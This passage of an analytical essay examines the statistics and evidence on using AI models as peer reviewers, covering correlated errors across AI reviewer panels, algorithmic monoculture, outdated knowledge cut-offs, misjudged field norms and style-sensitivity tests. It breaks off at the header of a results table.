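More reviews shrink only the last term, the independent error. Suppose quality has a variance of 1. Human reviewers have a shared-error variance of 0.2 and an independent-error variance of 2, while for AI reviewers these are 1.2 and 0.2. These numbers are invented, and they favor the AI reviewers, whose total error variance is 1.4 compared with 2.2 for human reviewers.

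| Panel | Variance of the average score | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 3.20 | 0.56 |
| One AI | 2.40 | 0.65 |
| Two humans | 2.20 | 0.67 |
| Four humans | 1.70 | 0.77 |
| Four AIs | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| Three humans and one AI | 1.58 | 0.80 |
| Two humans and two AIs | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| One human and three AIs | 1.85 | 0.74 |

An editor who can get only one review should choose the AI's. Going from one AI review to four would raise the correlation by 0.02, compared with 0.21 for human reviews. An unlimited number of AI reviews would reach a correlation of only 0.67, which two human reviewers achieve.

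The best panel in the table has three humans and one AI. In a simple average of four scores, the AI's shared error has a weight of one quarter, so it adds a sixteenth of its variance (0.075). Replacing one person with the AI also removes one of the four large independent errors. Replacing a second person with an AI makes the panel slightly worse, because the AI reviewers' shared error then has a weight of one half.

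The 0.80 figure holds only if the two kinds of shared error are unrelated. If people and models both overrate fluent papers, for instance, their errors partly add up. When the correlation between the two shared errors exceeds about 0.68, the mixed panel does worse than four humans.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

The errors of any two AI reviewers in this example correlate at 0.86 (1.2 / 1.4). That may be reasonable for one model run four times, but different models should have less in common. Researchers who study panels of AI judges summarise the overlap with a formula for the effective number of independent votes:

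effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel is worth *k* independent votes if *r* is 0 and only one if *r* is 1. The total can't exceed 1/*r*, however many judges join. In the worked example, the four humans are worth about 3.1 independent votes and the four AIs about 1.1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent voters of the same ability. On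 two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that predicted for independent voters.

Panels for other tasks give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, got 2.6 effective votes from 21 judges, although the panel outperformed each of its members. Its judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt, but not a fully independent opinion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured 3.5 effective votes among ten open-weight models and found that changing the family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

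None of these tasks is peer review, but Mueller's finding about correlated scoring errors supports the same conclusion. Suppose the AI reviewers in the worked example kept the same total error but had Kohli's correlation of 0.39. Four of them would then reach a correlation with quality of 0.75, almost as high as four humans. An editor who wants several AI reviews should therefore get them from different companies. As more reviewers were added, the correlation with quality would approach 0.80 for these models and 0.91 for people, so enlarging the panel would still help humans more.

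### Whether AI reviewers raise the same criticisms

A second review can be useful even if its score adds nothing, because it may identify a problem that the first one missed. To measure this, Kim and colleagues, who had scientists rate individual criticisms, also paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, which made 65,704 pairs. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two criticisms in each pair concerned the same part of the paper and made the same point about it. The model had agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, and Kim and colleagues corrected their percentages for its known errors.

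Pairs of criticisms matched 20.9% of the time when both came from AI reviewers, 5.1% when one came from an AI and one from a person, and 3.4% when both came from people. The sixfold difference between AI pairs and human pairs exaggerates how much more AI reviewers repeat each other, because the AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8. Shorter reviews have a higher match rate even when the number of shared points is the same. If two reviewers share three points, 3 of the 25 possible pairs match (12%) when each makes five points, but 3 of 81 match (3.7%) when each makes nine. Multiplying the match rates by the average number of pairs gives roughly 3.7 matches between two AI reviews and 2.6 between two human ones. With an average of only 4.2 criticisms per AI review, most of what a second AI reviewer wrote was probably a repeat.

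Coverage, the share of one reviewer's criticisms that someone else also made, is easier to interpret. One AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms. A second human reviewer covered about as many, 25.8%, with a list twice as long.

Three AI reviewers together made 46.3% of the human reviewers' specific criticisms. If each had an independent 27.1% chance of making any given criticism, they would have made about 61%. Some of the shortfall may be because certain criticisms are hard for any model to think of, but that is also a shared weakness. The three models commented on 83.0% of the parts of the paper that the human reviewers commented on, though often with a different complaint. If a journal replaced three people with three models, its authors would get feedback on most of the same parts of their papers but miss more than half of the specific criticisms.

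The AI reviewers also made criticisms that no human reviewer had made. These were 26% of all AI criticisms (uncertainty range about 16% to 35%). The scientists judged 81.8% of these new points correct, nearly the same as for points that people had also made (84.4%). Among the correct points, they rated 57.6% of the new ones as highly significant, compared with 63.5% of the shared ones. The first AI reviewer on a panel thus adds valid points that people overlook, but the scientists complained 28 times that the three AI reviews were redundant.

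Reviewers at real conferences also repeat each other more than they used to. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a model to list the separate problems in each review and match those that appeared in more than one review of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. The average review contained slightly more problems (7.3, up from 7.2), but a third review added fewer new ones (5.46, down from 6.12).

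AI use seems to account for part of the rise in overlap. When detection software flagged two reviews of a paper as AI-written or AI-edited, they overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, those the detector scored highest showed no such extra overlap, so the detector does not simply pick out people who make common criticisms. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev leaves open how much of that increase comes from AI use the software can't detect.

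More overlap between reviews can be useful, because the area chair can be more confident that a proof fails if two reviewers both notice it. The number of new problems in a third review fell by about 11% in one year. This is better evidence of lost information than the increased overlap, but a third review is still well worth having.

### The hivemind effect

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* uses the term "hivemind effect" for the tendency of AI reviews to resemble each other both within and across papers. To measure it, Baumann and colleagues used software that turns each review into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning. The similarity of two reviews is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They then took two kinds of average:

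- Within-paper similarity compares every pair of reviews of the same paper. A high value suggests that a second review adds little.
- Cross-paper similarity compares reviews of different papers. A high value suggests generic comments that could apply to almost anything.

The first two rows below come from the real ICLR 2026 reviews, and the non-AI column there includes reviews that people wrote with AI assistance. The other rows come from a simulation in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers, and they compare those reviews with the same papers' ICLR reviews.

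| Comparison | Non-AI reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews, across papers | 0.467 | 0.486 |
| Real reviews, across papers, weaknesses and questions only | 0.471 | 0.495 |
| Simulation, within papers | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Simulation, within papers, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Simulation, across papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Simulation, across papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 |

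The effect is small in real reviews. AI reviews are longer on average, and when Baumann and colleagues compared only reviews of similar length, the gap of 0.019 in the first row shrank to 0.009. The effect was much larger in the simulation, partly because both models had the same prompt and wrote in the same detailed format. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in 21.7% of its simulated reviews, while the most common phrase in real AI reviews appeared in only 0.8% of them.

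Reviewers who secretly use AI choose their own models and prompts, which adds some variety. A conference that ran one official AI reviewer on every submission would be closer to the simulation, so the weaker result from real reviews may understate the problem it would face.

Neither measure shows that AI reviewers make the same judgements. The vectors reflect phrasing as well as content, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that two reviews could use similar language to make different criticisms. The gap widened when they removed the summaries and lists of strengths, so boilerplate in those sections doesn't explain it, but a model can also phrase its criticisms in a uniform style. The cross-paper measure is especially weak evidence of shared judgement, because it compares reviews of different papers.

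The counts of shared criticisms are better evidence. Gusev tested how much style affects them by having a model polish or rewrite pairs of human reviews while keeping their points. Overlap rose by only 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, while the gaps between flagged and unflagged pairs at ICLR were 3.0 to 4.5 points. Style therefore explains perhaps a tenth to a third of that gap, and the rest probably comes from which problems the reviewers raised.

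Developers can make AI reviews more or less uniform. On the diversity measure in *ScholarPeer* (2026), human committees scored 0.43, while models fine-tuned to write reviews scored only 0.01 to 0.02. The ScholarPeer system, in which several AI agents search the literature and question the paper, reached 0.31, apparently because each run followed a slightly different path. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that models trained on AI-written reviews gave a narrower range of ratings and produced more similar text. Since about a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews were AI-generated, this problem now affects anyone who trains a reviewer on public data. That paper also warns that more diverse reviews are not necessarily better.

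### The same verdict at every venue

The panel calculation concerns one decision about one paper. Another problem arises when many journals and conferences use the same model, a situation that economists and computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture. One unexpected fault could then affect all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended and is more accurate than the people it replaces.

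Their model has two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human ranking, which is independent of its rival's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human ranking. If both firms use it, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking it would get a fresh opinion, and its first choice would often still be available. It does better on average with its own ranking.
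2. Now make the algorithm more accurate, until a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with either ranking.
3. At this point the firm is still worse off than if neither firm had the algorithm, because a rival with a more accurate ranking is more likely to take the best candidates. The same is true of the other firm.
4. If the algorithm is very slightly better still, each firm does best by using it whatever the other does. Both use it, and together they hire worse people than two human rankings would have found.

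The proof assumes, among other things, that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also covers only a limited range of accuracy. If the algorithm is good enough, both firms gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves open whether the same holds in other models. The theorem is therefore a reason to check whether shared AI reviewers would make publishing worse, but it doesn't establish whether they would.

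Journals also differ from these firms because authors normally submit a paper to one journal at a time and can try another if the first rejects it. Suppose a good but borderline paper has an independent 50% chance of acceptance at each of three venues. The chance that all three reject it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so it gets in somewhere 87.5% of the time. If all three venues instead rely on one model that always gives the same paper the same verdict, they will all accept it or all reject it. Each venue would still accept 50% of such papers, but the other half would never appear.

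Independent verdicts give weak papers more chances too. A weak paper has a 38% chance of getting into at least one of the three venues by luck if its chance per attempt is 14.9%, the figure used earlier from the experiment by Beygelzimer and colleagues.

Which effect matters more depends on the mix of submissions. Take 100 papers of the first kind and 300 of the second, again as an assumption, and let the authors try up to three venues:

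| | One shared, fixed verdict | Three independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers published (of 100) | 50 | 88 |
| Weak papers published (of 300) | 45 | 115 |
| Submissions that need review | 400 | about 950 |

Independent verdicts add 38 good papers to those accepted, but they also add 70 weak ones and more than double the reviewing. Someone who thinks readers can ignore a weak paper but lose a good one that never appears would accept that trade. In a field where doctors or policymakers act on published results, the shared verdict might be better.

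Actual monoculture would be less complete than this. Guo's experiments showed that two versions of one company's model can give opposite verdicts on most of the papers they review, so a paper rejected at one journal might get a positive review at the next because that journal still uses the older version. Most venues would also keep some human reviewers. Wilder, in *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing*, considers a panel of three that accepts a paper if at least two reviewers like it. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of liking the paper, the panel accepts it half the time. If an AI with a predictable opinion replaces one reviewer, a paper the AI likes needs only one of the two humans to like it, so its chance of acceptance rises to 75%. A paper the AI dislikes needs both, so its chance falls to 25%.

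These differences build up if the same AI is on the panel at all three venues. The paper it favors is accepted by at least one venue 98% of the time and the paper it does not favor 58% of the time, compared with 87.5% for both under human panels. A human reviewer may have equally strong preferences but reviews only a few papers, whereas the AI votes on every one. Wilder expects authors to learn which papers the AI favors and choose their research accordingly.

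### What disagreement tells an area chair

Area chairs often use disagreement among reviewers to decide where to spend their time. When reviewers split, a chair can read the paper, compare their reasons or ask for another opinion. When reviewers agree, the chair usually moves on. This works only if agreement is a sign that the reviewers are right.

The worked example shows how estimating the error of an average score from the spread of the individual scores can mislead a chair. Four human scores for a paper have a standard deviation of about 1.41, which suggests that their average is typically off by about 0.71. The true figure, including shared error, is 0.84, so the chair's estimate is a little too low. Four AI scores have a standard deviation of only 0.45, which suggests an error of 0.22, about a third of the estimate for humans. The true figure is 1.12, so the AI average is typically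 further from the truth than the human one.

Kohli found the same problem in real data. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters as accurate as the individual models would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. The models were unanimous and wrong on 29 of the 1,000 items, and a person who checked only the items on which they disagreed would have missed those errors. Statistical tests can go wrong in a similar way. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, models chose between pairs of answers, and 79% of the samples gave a significant result when the analysis counted every vote as separate evidence, but only 52% did when it counted each pair once.

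In the extreme case, AI reviewers almost never disagree because they accept nearly every paper. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly 100% of the manuscripts, and the other two accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than 25%. The verdicts from any of those four models would have given an area chair almost no help in choosing papers. These models are now old, but some newer ones reject papers almost as uniformly.

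When human reviewers disagree, they also give reasons that a chair can check, such as an earlier paper that only one of them knew about. Several reviews from one model will tend to share the same gaps in knowledge, so the chair has no reason to look for what they missed.

### Unconventional work

Uniform verdicts are likely to matter most for papers that divide opinion. Suppose that an unusual paper appeals to only one human reviewer in four. Under Wilder's rule of two positive reviews out of three, a human panel accepts it about 16% of the time, and its chance of being accepted by at least one of three venues is 40%. If an AI that rates such work poorly takes one seat at every venue, both human reviewers must like the paper, and its overall chance falls to 18%. Wilder calls what such authors lose a "lucky escape". But if the AI rates unusual work highly, the paper's chance rises to 82%,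 so the effect depends on which papers AI reviewers favor.

*Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, presented at the American Sociological Association's annual meeting in August 2026, used data from a major computer science conference to simulate review panels with different proportions of human and AI reviewers. The AI reviews were more positive than the human reviews and more similar to one another. As the share of AI reviewers grew, decisions became more favourable overall and shifted towards application-focused topics and away from foundational and critical work.

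A real conference can't accept more papers just because its reviewers are more positive, so the shift between topics is the more important result. If AI reviewers raise every paper's score but raise those of applied papers most, foundational papers will lose places. The simulation covers only one field and doesn't let authors respond to the change. Some real authors would presumably move to the favoured topics, which would make the shift larger.

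Two other studies suggest how an AI reviewer might disadvantage unusual papers without any explicit bias against them. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews mentioned originality considerably less often than unassisted ones at ICLR, but only marginally less often at NeurIPS. A reviewer who says little about originality gives an original paper little credit for its main strength. However, the unassisted reviews came from earlier years, so the difference may reflect other changes in reviewing habits.

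*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* found that missing comparisons with existing methods were a more common complaint in LLM reviews than in human ones. That criticism is fair for a paper with a claimed improvement on those methods, but less useful for a paper on a new question, because there may be nothing suitable to compare it with.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) also provides some direct evidence of persistent rejection. It simulated repeated rounds of AI review and revision, and some human-written papers kept getting low scores throughout. In the real ICLR reviews, experts had considered some of these papers valuable. Their authors could reasonably hope for a better reception from human reviewers next time, but revising and resubmitting would not have helped them if every venue used similar AI reviewers.

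### How much human disagreement is noise

Supporters of AI review can reply that human disagreement is less valuable than these arguments imply. Much of it comes from oversights or borderline papers, and the survey of split decisions by Beygelzimer and colleagues found both. An author whose paper is rejected because a reviewer misread a table does not benefit from having a diverse pool of reviewers.

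Baumann and colleagues answer that human reviewers make different errors, which partly cancel out, while AI models make similar errors because they have similar training. The worked example only partly supports this. Averaging four human scores leaves an independent-error variance of 0.5, more than twice the variance of their shared error. A journal that relies on one human reviewer gets no cancellation and, under the example's assumptions, would make better decisions with one AI.

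Luck is also a poor way to protect unconventional work, because it helps confused papers as much as brilliant ones. A conference that wants to publish more risky research could, for example, ask reviewers to identify it. But the reply goes too far if it treats all disagreement as luck. When a reviewer likes an odd paper because she works on a related problem, her support is evidence, and averaging it with three indifferent reviews discards some of it.

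The noise argument is stronger for scores than for comments. In the study by Kim and colleagues, human reviewers rarely made the same criticisms, but specialists judged most of those criticisms correct, even the ones from the lowest-rated reviewers. The reviews therefore differed mostly because reviewers noticed different real problems. A journal that removed this variety to get more consistent scores would lose many valid criticisms, including some important ones.

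Neither NeurIPS experiment could separate noise from perspective, because each reviewer scored a paper only once. A conference could estimate the noise by asking some reviewers to score the same papers again a few months later. Any change in a reviewer's own score would be noise, while differences between reviewers that persist would probably reflect different standards or knowledge. Reviewers would remember some of the papers, so the estimate would be a minimum.

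Even without that test, some judgements are safer to standardise than others. Wilder suggests that a preference against papers with mistaken proofs is probably fine to apply everywhere, because almost all researchers share it. Researchers disagree far more about which topics are important, and relying on a single model for those judgements would impose its preferences on questions the field has not settled.

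## Outdated knowledge and unfamiliar field norms

Whether a result is new, unlike whether a proof is correct, depends on what other researchers have published. A language model learns about their work from its training data, which ends at a certain date, called the knowledge cut-off. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, lists cut-offs of July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 reviewed a paper submitted in September 2026 without web search, its knowledge would be about 13 months out of date.

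### Work the model has never seen

If a paper compares its method with the best one available, but that one came out after the model's training cut-off, the model may not recognise it and may ask for a comparison with an older method it knows. The model may also assume a newly released dataset is made up, or praise an idea as original because it has never seen the paper that first presented it.

The clearest measurement of the effect of outdated knowledge comes from a related task, checking whether references are real. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve language models on bibliographic entries without search tools. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real papers from 2021–2023 as fabricated, and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which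 have the latest training cut-offs of the twelve, wrongly flagged 12.0% and 7.3% of the newer papers, and did about as well on these as on older ones.

It is unclear whether the two Claude models judge unfamiliar entries more carefully or remember these papers. A memory test supported the first explanation for Opus 4.7. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-flag rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed which models did best. A model writing a review, rather than looking for fakes, would presumably raise fewer false flags.

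ICLR searched its 2026 submissions for references to nonexistent publications, but Kim, Brendel and Reizinger note that its automated checker had a significant false-positive rate. If 2% of 1,000 recent references were fabricated, GPT-5.1, at its error rate, would wrongly flag about 744 real references and correctly flag at most 20 fabricated ones.

Every copy of a model has the same gap in its knowledge, so this is shared error. Suppose each human reviewer has a 40% chance of knowing a recent paper. Three reviewers will all miss it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), but a model that has never seen it will miss it on every run. A second model helps only if its training data are more recent, so choosing one from a different company is not enough. The eight models with the highest error rates came from several companies.

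### Novelty judged against an old literature

Whether an idea counts as novel depends on which earlier papers it is compared with. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this to test software that checks research proposals for novelty. They rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 disguised proposals and ran each check against a small collection of earlier work, either with or without the original paper. A good check should reject the proposal when the collection includes the original and pass it when the original is missing. A model whose training cut-off predates the original paper also lacks it for comparison, so it would call a copy new even if it reasoned perfectly.

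Making the check stricter is a poor remedy. Liu and colleagues also tested 400 ideas that were absent from the earlier literature but that researchers later published, at least in part. The existing checks that rejected the most copies also tended to reject the most of these ideas. A new check, which splits each proposal into claims and compares each with earlier claims, caught 97% of the copies and rejected only 1.5% of the later-published ideas. However, these were short proposals written by a model, and a full paper may be harder to divide into claims.

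Adding newer papers helps only if the software uses them properly. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) tested whether software gives a paper a lower novelty score when comparing it with later literature, which may have absorbed its ideas. No system did so reliably.

AI reviewers also differ in ways that a knowledge cut-off can't explain. Phan and colleagues tested five systems on papers that appeared after every system's cut-off. When one system, SEA-E, commented on novelty, it called the work novel 83% of the time, compared with 62% for human reviewers and 41% for another system, DeepReview. Outdated knowledge of the literature should make papers look too novel to both systems, so DeepReview's low rate must have another cause.

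The best evidence that newer knowledge is not enough comes from finance. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o score papers from 2024 conferences, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. The model's knowledge cut-off was only three months before the first conference. Its correctness scores predicted publication, but its originality and significance scores did not. GPT-5, with a cut-off a year later, showed the same pattern. Giving GPT-4o a referee guide that stresses importance didn't help either.

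Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. This conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because only 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals. For GPT-5, the coefficient linking significance scores to publication was 0.39, with a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to 1.0, which easily includes the correctness coefficient of 0.68. The study does show that neither a later knowledge cut-off nor general advice produced a clear improvement.

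### What web search repairs and what it introduces

A model with web search can look up an unfamiliar baseline instead of guessing. Żurawicki and colleagues suggest that a lack of outside sources may be one reason the AI reviewers they tested struggled to give valid citations.

A failed search does not prove that a paper is fake. When Kim, Brendel and Reizinger let Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up each reference, its rate of false flags more than tripled, to 43.1%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database has gaps and new papers take time to appear. Reminding models of their cut-off reduced false flags, mostly because the models then gave no verdict. Telling an editor that a reference could not be confirmed is more useful than wrongly calling it fake.

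Results improved when a rule-based program checked the databases first and passed only the uncertain references to a model. With Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this setup caught 99% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. These figures are probably optimistic, because Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed the program alongside the test.

A conference must also decide which sources the model may use. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 system searched the web only when assessing a paper's significance, and that its instructions limited references to published work at relevant venues. The second restriction keeps out unreliable pages, but machine-learning researchers often post papers online months before a conference publishes them, so it also excludes some of the recent work that search should supply.

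Search can also lead an AI reviewer to use evidence that appeared after a paper's release. In the study by Kim and colleagues, specialists who rated individual criticisms of Nature-family papers raised this objection in nine comments. A 2022 paper, for example, described DeepSolid, a neural network for calculating the properties of solids. Claude Opus 4.5 cited a 2024 analysis to dispute the paper's claims of good performance. The specialist marked the criticism incorrect because the results were good by the standards of 2022 and nobody could have made this objection then.

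Kim and colleagues call such errors an artefact of reviewing old papers, since a reviewer in real use would see a paper before the later work existed. This is mostly right, but journal review can take months, and a search late in the process could find work the authors had no chance to read. An editor may want to know about a later refutation before printing a claim, but the review should present it as new evidence, not as something the authors overlooked.

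Searches can be limited to work from before the submission date, but dates on the web are unreliable. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, found that databases sometimes fill in a missing date with 1 January. Its tools therefore recheck the date of every result and remove links to later papers that cite it. None of the 8,071 records the tools returned had a date after the cut-off.

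An old page can contain newer information if someone has updated it. *OracleProto* (2026), which tests forecasting, audited 10,000 search results that had passed its date filter and found later facts in 1.37% of them. An AI reviewer that read 50 such results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one later fact. Many of these facts would be harmless, so a tester could grade leaks into reviews as *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) does, from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the answer itself).

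A date filter on searches can't remove what the model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised the lack of task-specific fine-tuning in polyBERT, an early language model for polymers. Such fine-tuning is now standard practice, but the specialist replied that polyBERT "was very early". Claude knew current practice and made no allowance for the paper's age, so it could make this mistake without a search.

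### Criticisms that ignore what a field accepts

The specialists wrote 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviews. The largest group, 54 comments, concerned missing knowledge of a field's norms. In another 46, the specialists objected to demands as too harsh, unrealistic or outside the paper's scope. Because the comments were optional, these counts don't measure how often each fault occurred.

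One example comes from a paper by LHCb, an experiment at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The physicists estimated the number of signal events in their data by fitting a curve whose shape they had partly fixed using simulations. GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders could not reproduce the result because the paper did not list the fixed values or provide the full statistical model in machine-readable form. It recommended publishing both.

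The specialist agreed that the paper did not contain this information but called the comment irrelevant. CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it with a paper, except in special cases. GPT-5.2 had described the paper correctly and applied a reasonable general standard of open science, but it mistakenly treated normal practice in the field as a fault of this paper.

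Rejecting a paper for following CERN's policy would be unfair because its authors can't change that policy, although the norm may be the problem and an outsider may be well placed to say so. An AI reviewer that knew the norm could still mention the limit on reproducibility without presenting it as a reason for major revision.

Specialists can also be too quick to defend their field. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an ecology paper for projecting species losses of up to 89% from models whose main variables explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. The specialist replied that the AI "does not understand how hard ecology is" and that 36% is impressive. This is a convincing defence of the best models, but it does not address the ones that explained 5%.

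Excessive demands often have a similar cause, and a model can make them even when its facts are correct. In reviewing a brain-imaging paper on psychiatric disorders, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the gene-activity maps came from healthy people, although illness may change gene activity. The specialist considered this accurate but not constructive, since the authors could not realistically fix it. According to Kim and colleagues, no comparable map of patients exists, and a human reviewer would typically ask the authors to acknowledge the limitation.

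### Claims that something is missing

In 37 comments, specialists pointed out that an AI reviewer had said something was missing from a paper that contained it. For example, one paper projected levels of fine-particle air pollution in China using the results of global climate models. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly warned that these models tend to underestimate pollution in heavily polluted regions, but wrongly said that the paper did not correct for this. Eight lines of the manuscript describe a calibration procedure, including an equation, that adjusts the modelled levels to match measurements from 2012–2017.

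Kim and colleagues blame the way AI agents handle long material. An agent reads the manuscript, supplementary files, code and web pages, and when these exceed the amount of text it can process at once, it replaces earlier parts with a summary, which may omit a detail such as the calibration. This explanation is plausible because half of the papers came with 18 or more code files, but Kim and colleagues report no experiment that tests it.

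Other errors seem to have different causes. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrongly stated that a paper on brain scanning did not describe its imaging methods, when the description was there but had no heading of its own. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes an ICLR 2026 review that criticized a paper for "too much empty space", probably because the model could not read the figures. In another case, a reviewer insisted that key information was missing when it was present, and the authors withdrew the paper. The AAAI-26 system gave its model both the original PDF and a plain-text version, which should make unread figures less likely.

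Human reviewers overlook things too, although Kim and colleagues list this among the weaknesses that humans do not share. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students check reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023, mostly before ChatGPT existed. They found that 15.2% of the criticisms rested on a false premise and that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

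### A test for each fault

These faults need different remedies, so a tester should measure them separately.

| Fault | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing recent facts | Compare reviews of papers from before and after the cut-off | A literature search limited by date |
| Not knowing what a field accepts | Describe the same practice in a field that accepts it and in one that does not | Examples of specialists' judgements, and a specialist to decide how serious a point is |
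| Losing track of a long document | Move a passage, or change its heading, and review the paper again | A search of the whole paper before claiming that something is absent |

For the first test, the tester turns off web search and counts false statements about the literature. Newer papers may be harder to check, so a second model with a later cut-off should review the same papers. In the reference-checking results, for example, GPT-5.1's false-flag rate rose by 34.8 percentage points between the older and newer papers, while Sonnet 4.6's fell by 0.7 points. If the newer papers had been harder for both models, both rates should have risen.

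The tester also needs to know the model's real knowledge cut-off. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists three dates for GPT-OSS 120B: July 2024 from the developer, September 2021 from the model's output when asked, and September 2023 from a test of its knowledge of events. Leaving out papers from the period in doubt is safest.

In the second test, a reviewer applying each field's norms correctly should object to unreleased fit parameters in a field where authors normally publish them, but not in a paper from CERN. Specialists should judge separately whether each criticism is true and whether their field would expect authors to act on it. The test should also include human reviewers from neighbouring fields, whose criticisms the specialists would rate without knowing who wrote them. If a physicist from outside CERN asks for the same parameters, the problem is a lack of specialist knowledge rather than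 something specific to AI. An editor could then choose a human reviewer who knows the field better, but every copy of the model would keep producing the same criticism.

For the third test, the tester could make two versions of the air-quality paper, one with a clear heading for the calibration procedure and one without the supplementary files and code. If only the heading helps, the model probably relies too much on headings. If only removing the files and code helps, the more likely cause is too much material. Human reviewers should receive the same versions, since they also skip appendices.

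A tester can also quickly check a single criticism by showing the model the passage it apparently missed and asking whether the objection still stands. The air-quality criticism should disappear, but the CERN one would remain however many times the model reread the paper, because the paper does omit the parameters.

Automating these checks is harder. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests software by inserting unsupported statements into reviews and measuring whether the software can find them. Ryu and colleagues asked eight models to identify misinformed criticisms and questions, and the models' agreement with the human judges had a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4. Those models are now old, but a journal would still be wise to have the software quote the passage that contradicts a criticism, so that an editor can check it in a few seconds.

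## Sensitivity to writing style and author identity

Even an expert reviewer may respond to things other than the science, such as how confidently the authors write or where they work. An editor can test a language model for this by having it review two versions of the same paper.

### How to run a style test

1. Have a model write two versions of each paper that differ in one feature, such as the number of hedges (words like "may" and "suggests" that signal doubt).
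2. Check that this feature changed and that the claims, methods and numbers did not.
3. Have the AI reviewer score each version in a fresh session, with the same prompt.
4. Subtract one score from the other for each paper and average the differences.
5. Compare this average gap with the gap that run-to-run variation alone would produce.

For the last step, let *s* be the standard deviation of a paper's score between runs and *n* the number of papers. If the style makes no difference, the average gap has a standard error of

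*s* × √(2/*n*)

and a gap more than twice that size is unlikely to be chance.

A test of how writing style affects scores should compare two rewrites of each paper, because rewriting can itself change the score. In the study described next, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average score of 5.29, the confident rewrites 4.74 and the hedged rewrites 4.52. The hedged rewrites scored 0.77 points below the originals but only 0.22 below the confident rewrites, so comparing them with the originals would have overstated the penalty for hedging.

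### Confident and hedged wording

In October 2026, Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran this test on their 504 ICLR 2026 papers. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each paper, following detailed instructions that drew on linguistic research. Six other models then reviewed the versions without seeing the authors' names. Pairs not counted in the second or third column of the table are ties.

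| Model | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Ratio | Average gap (points) | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
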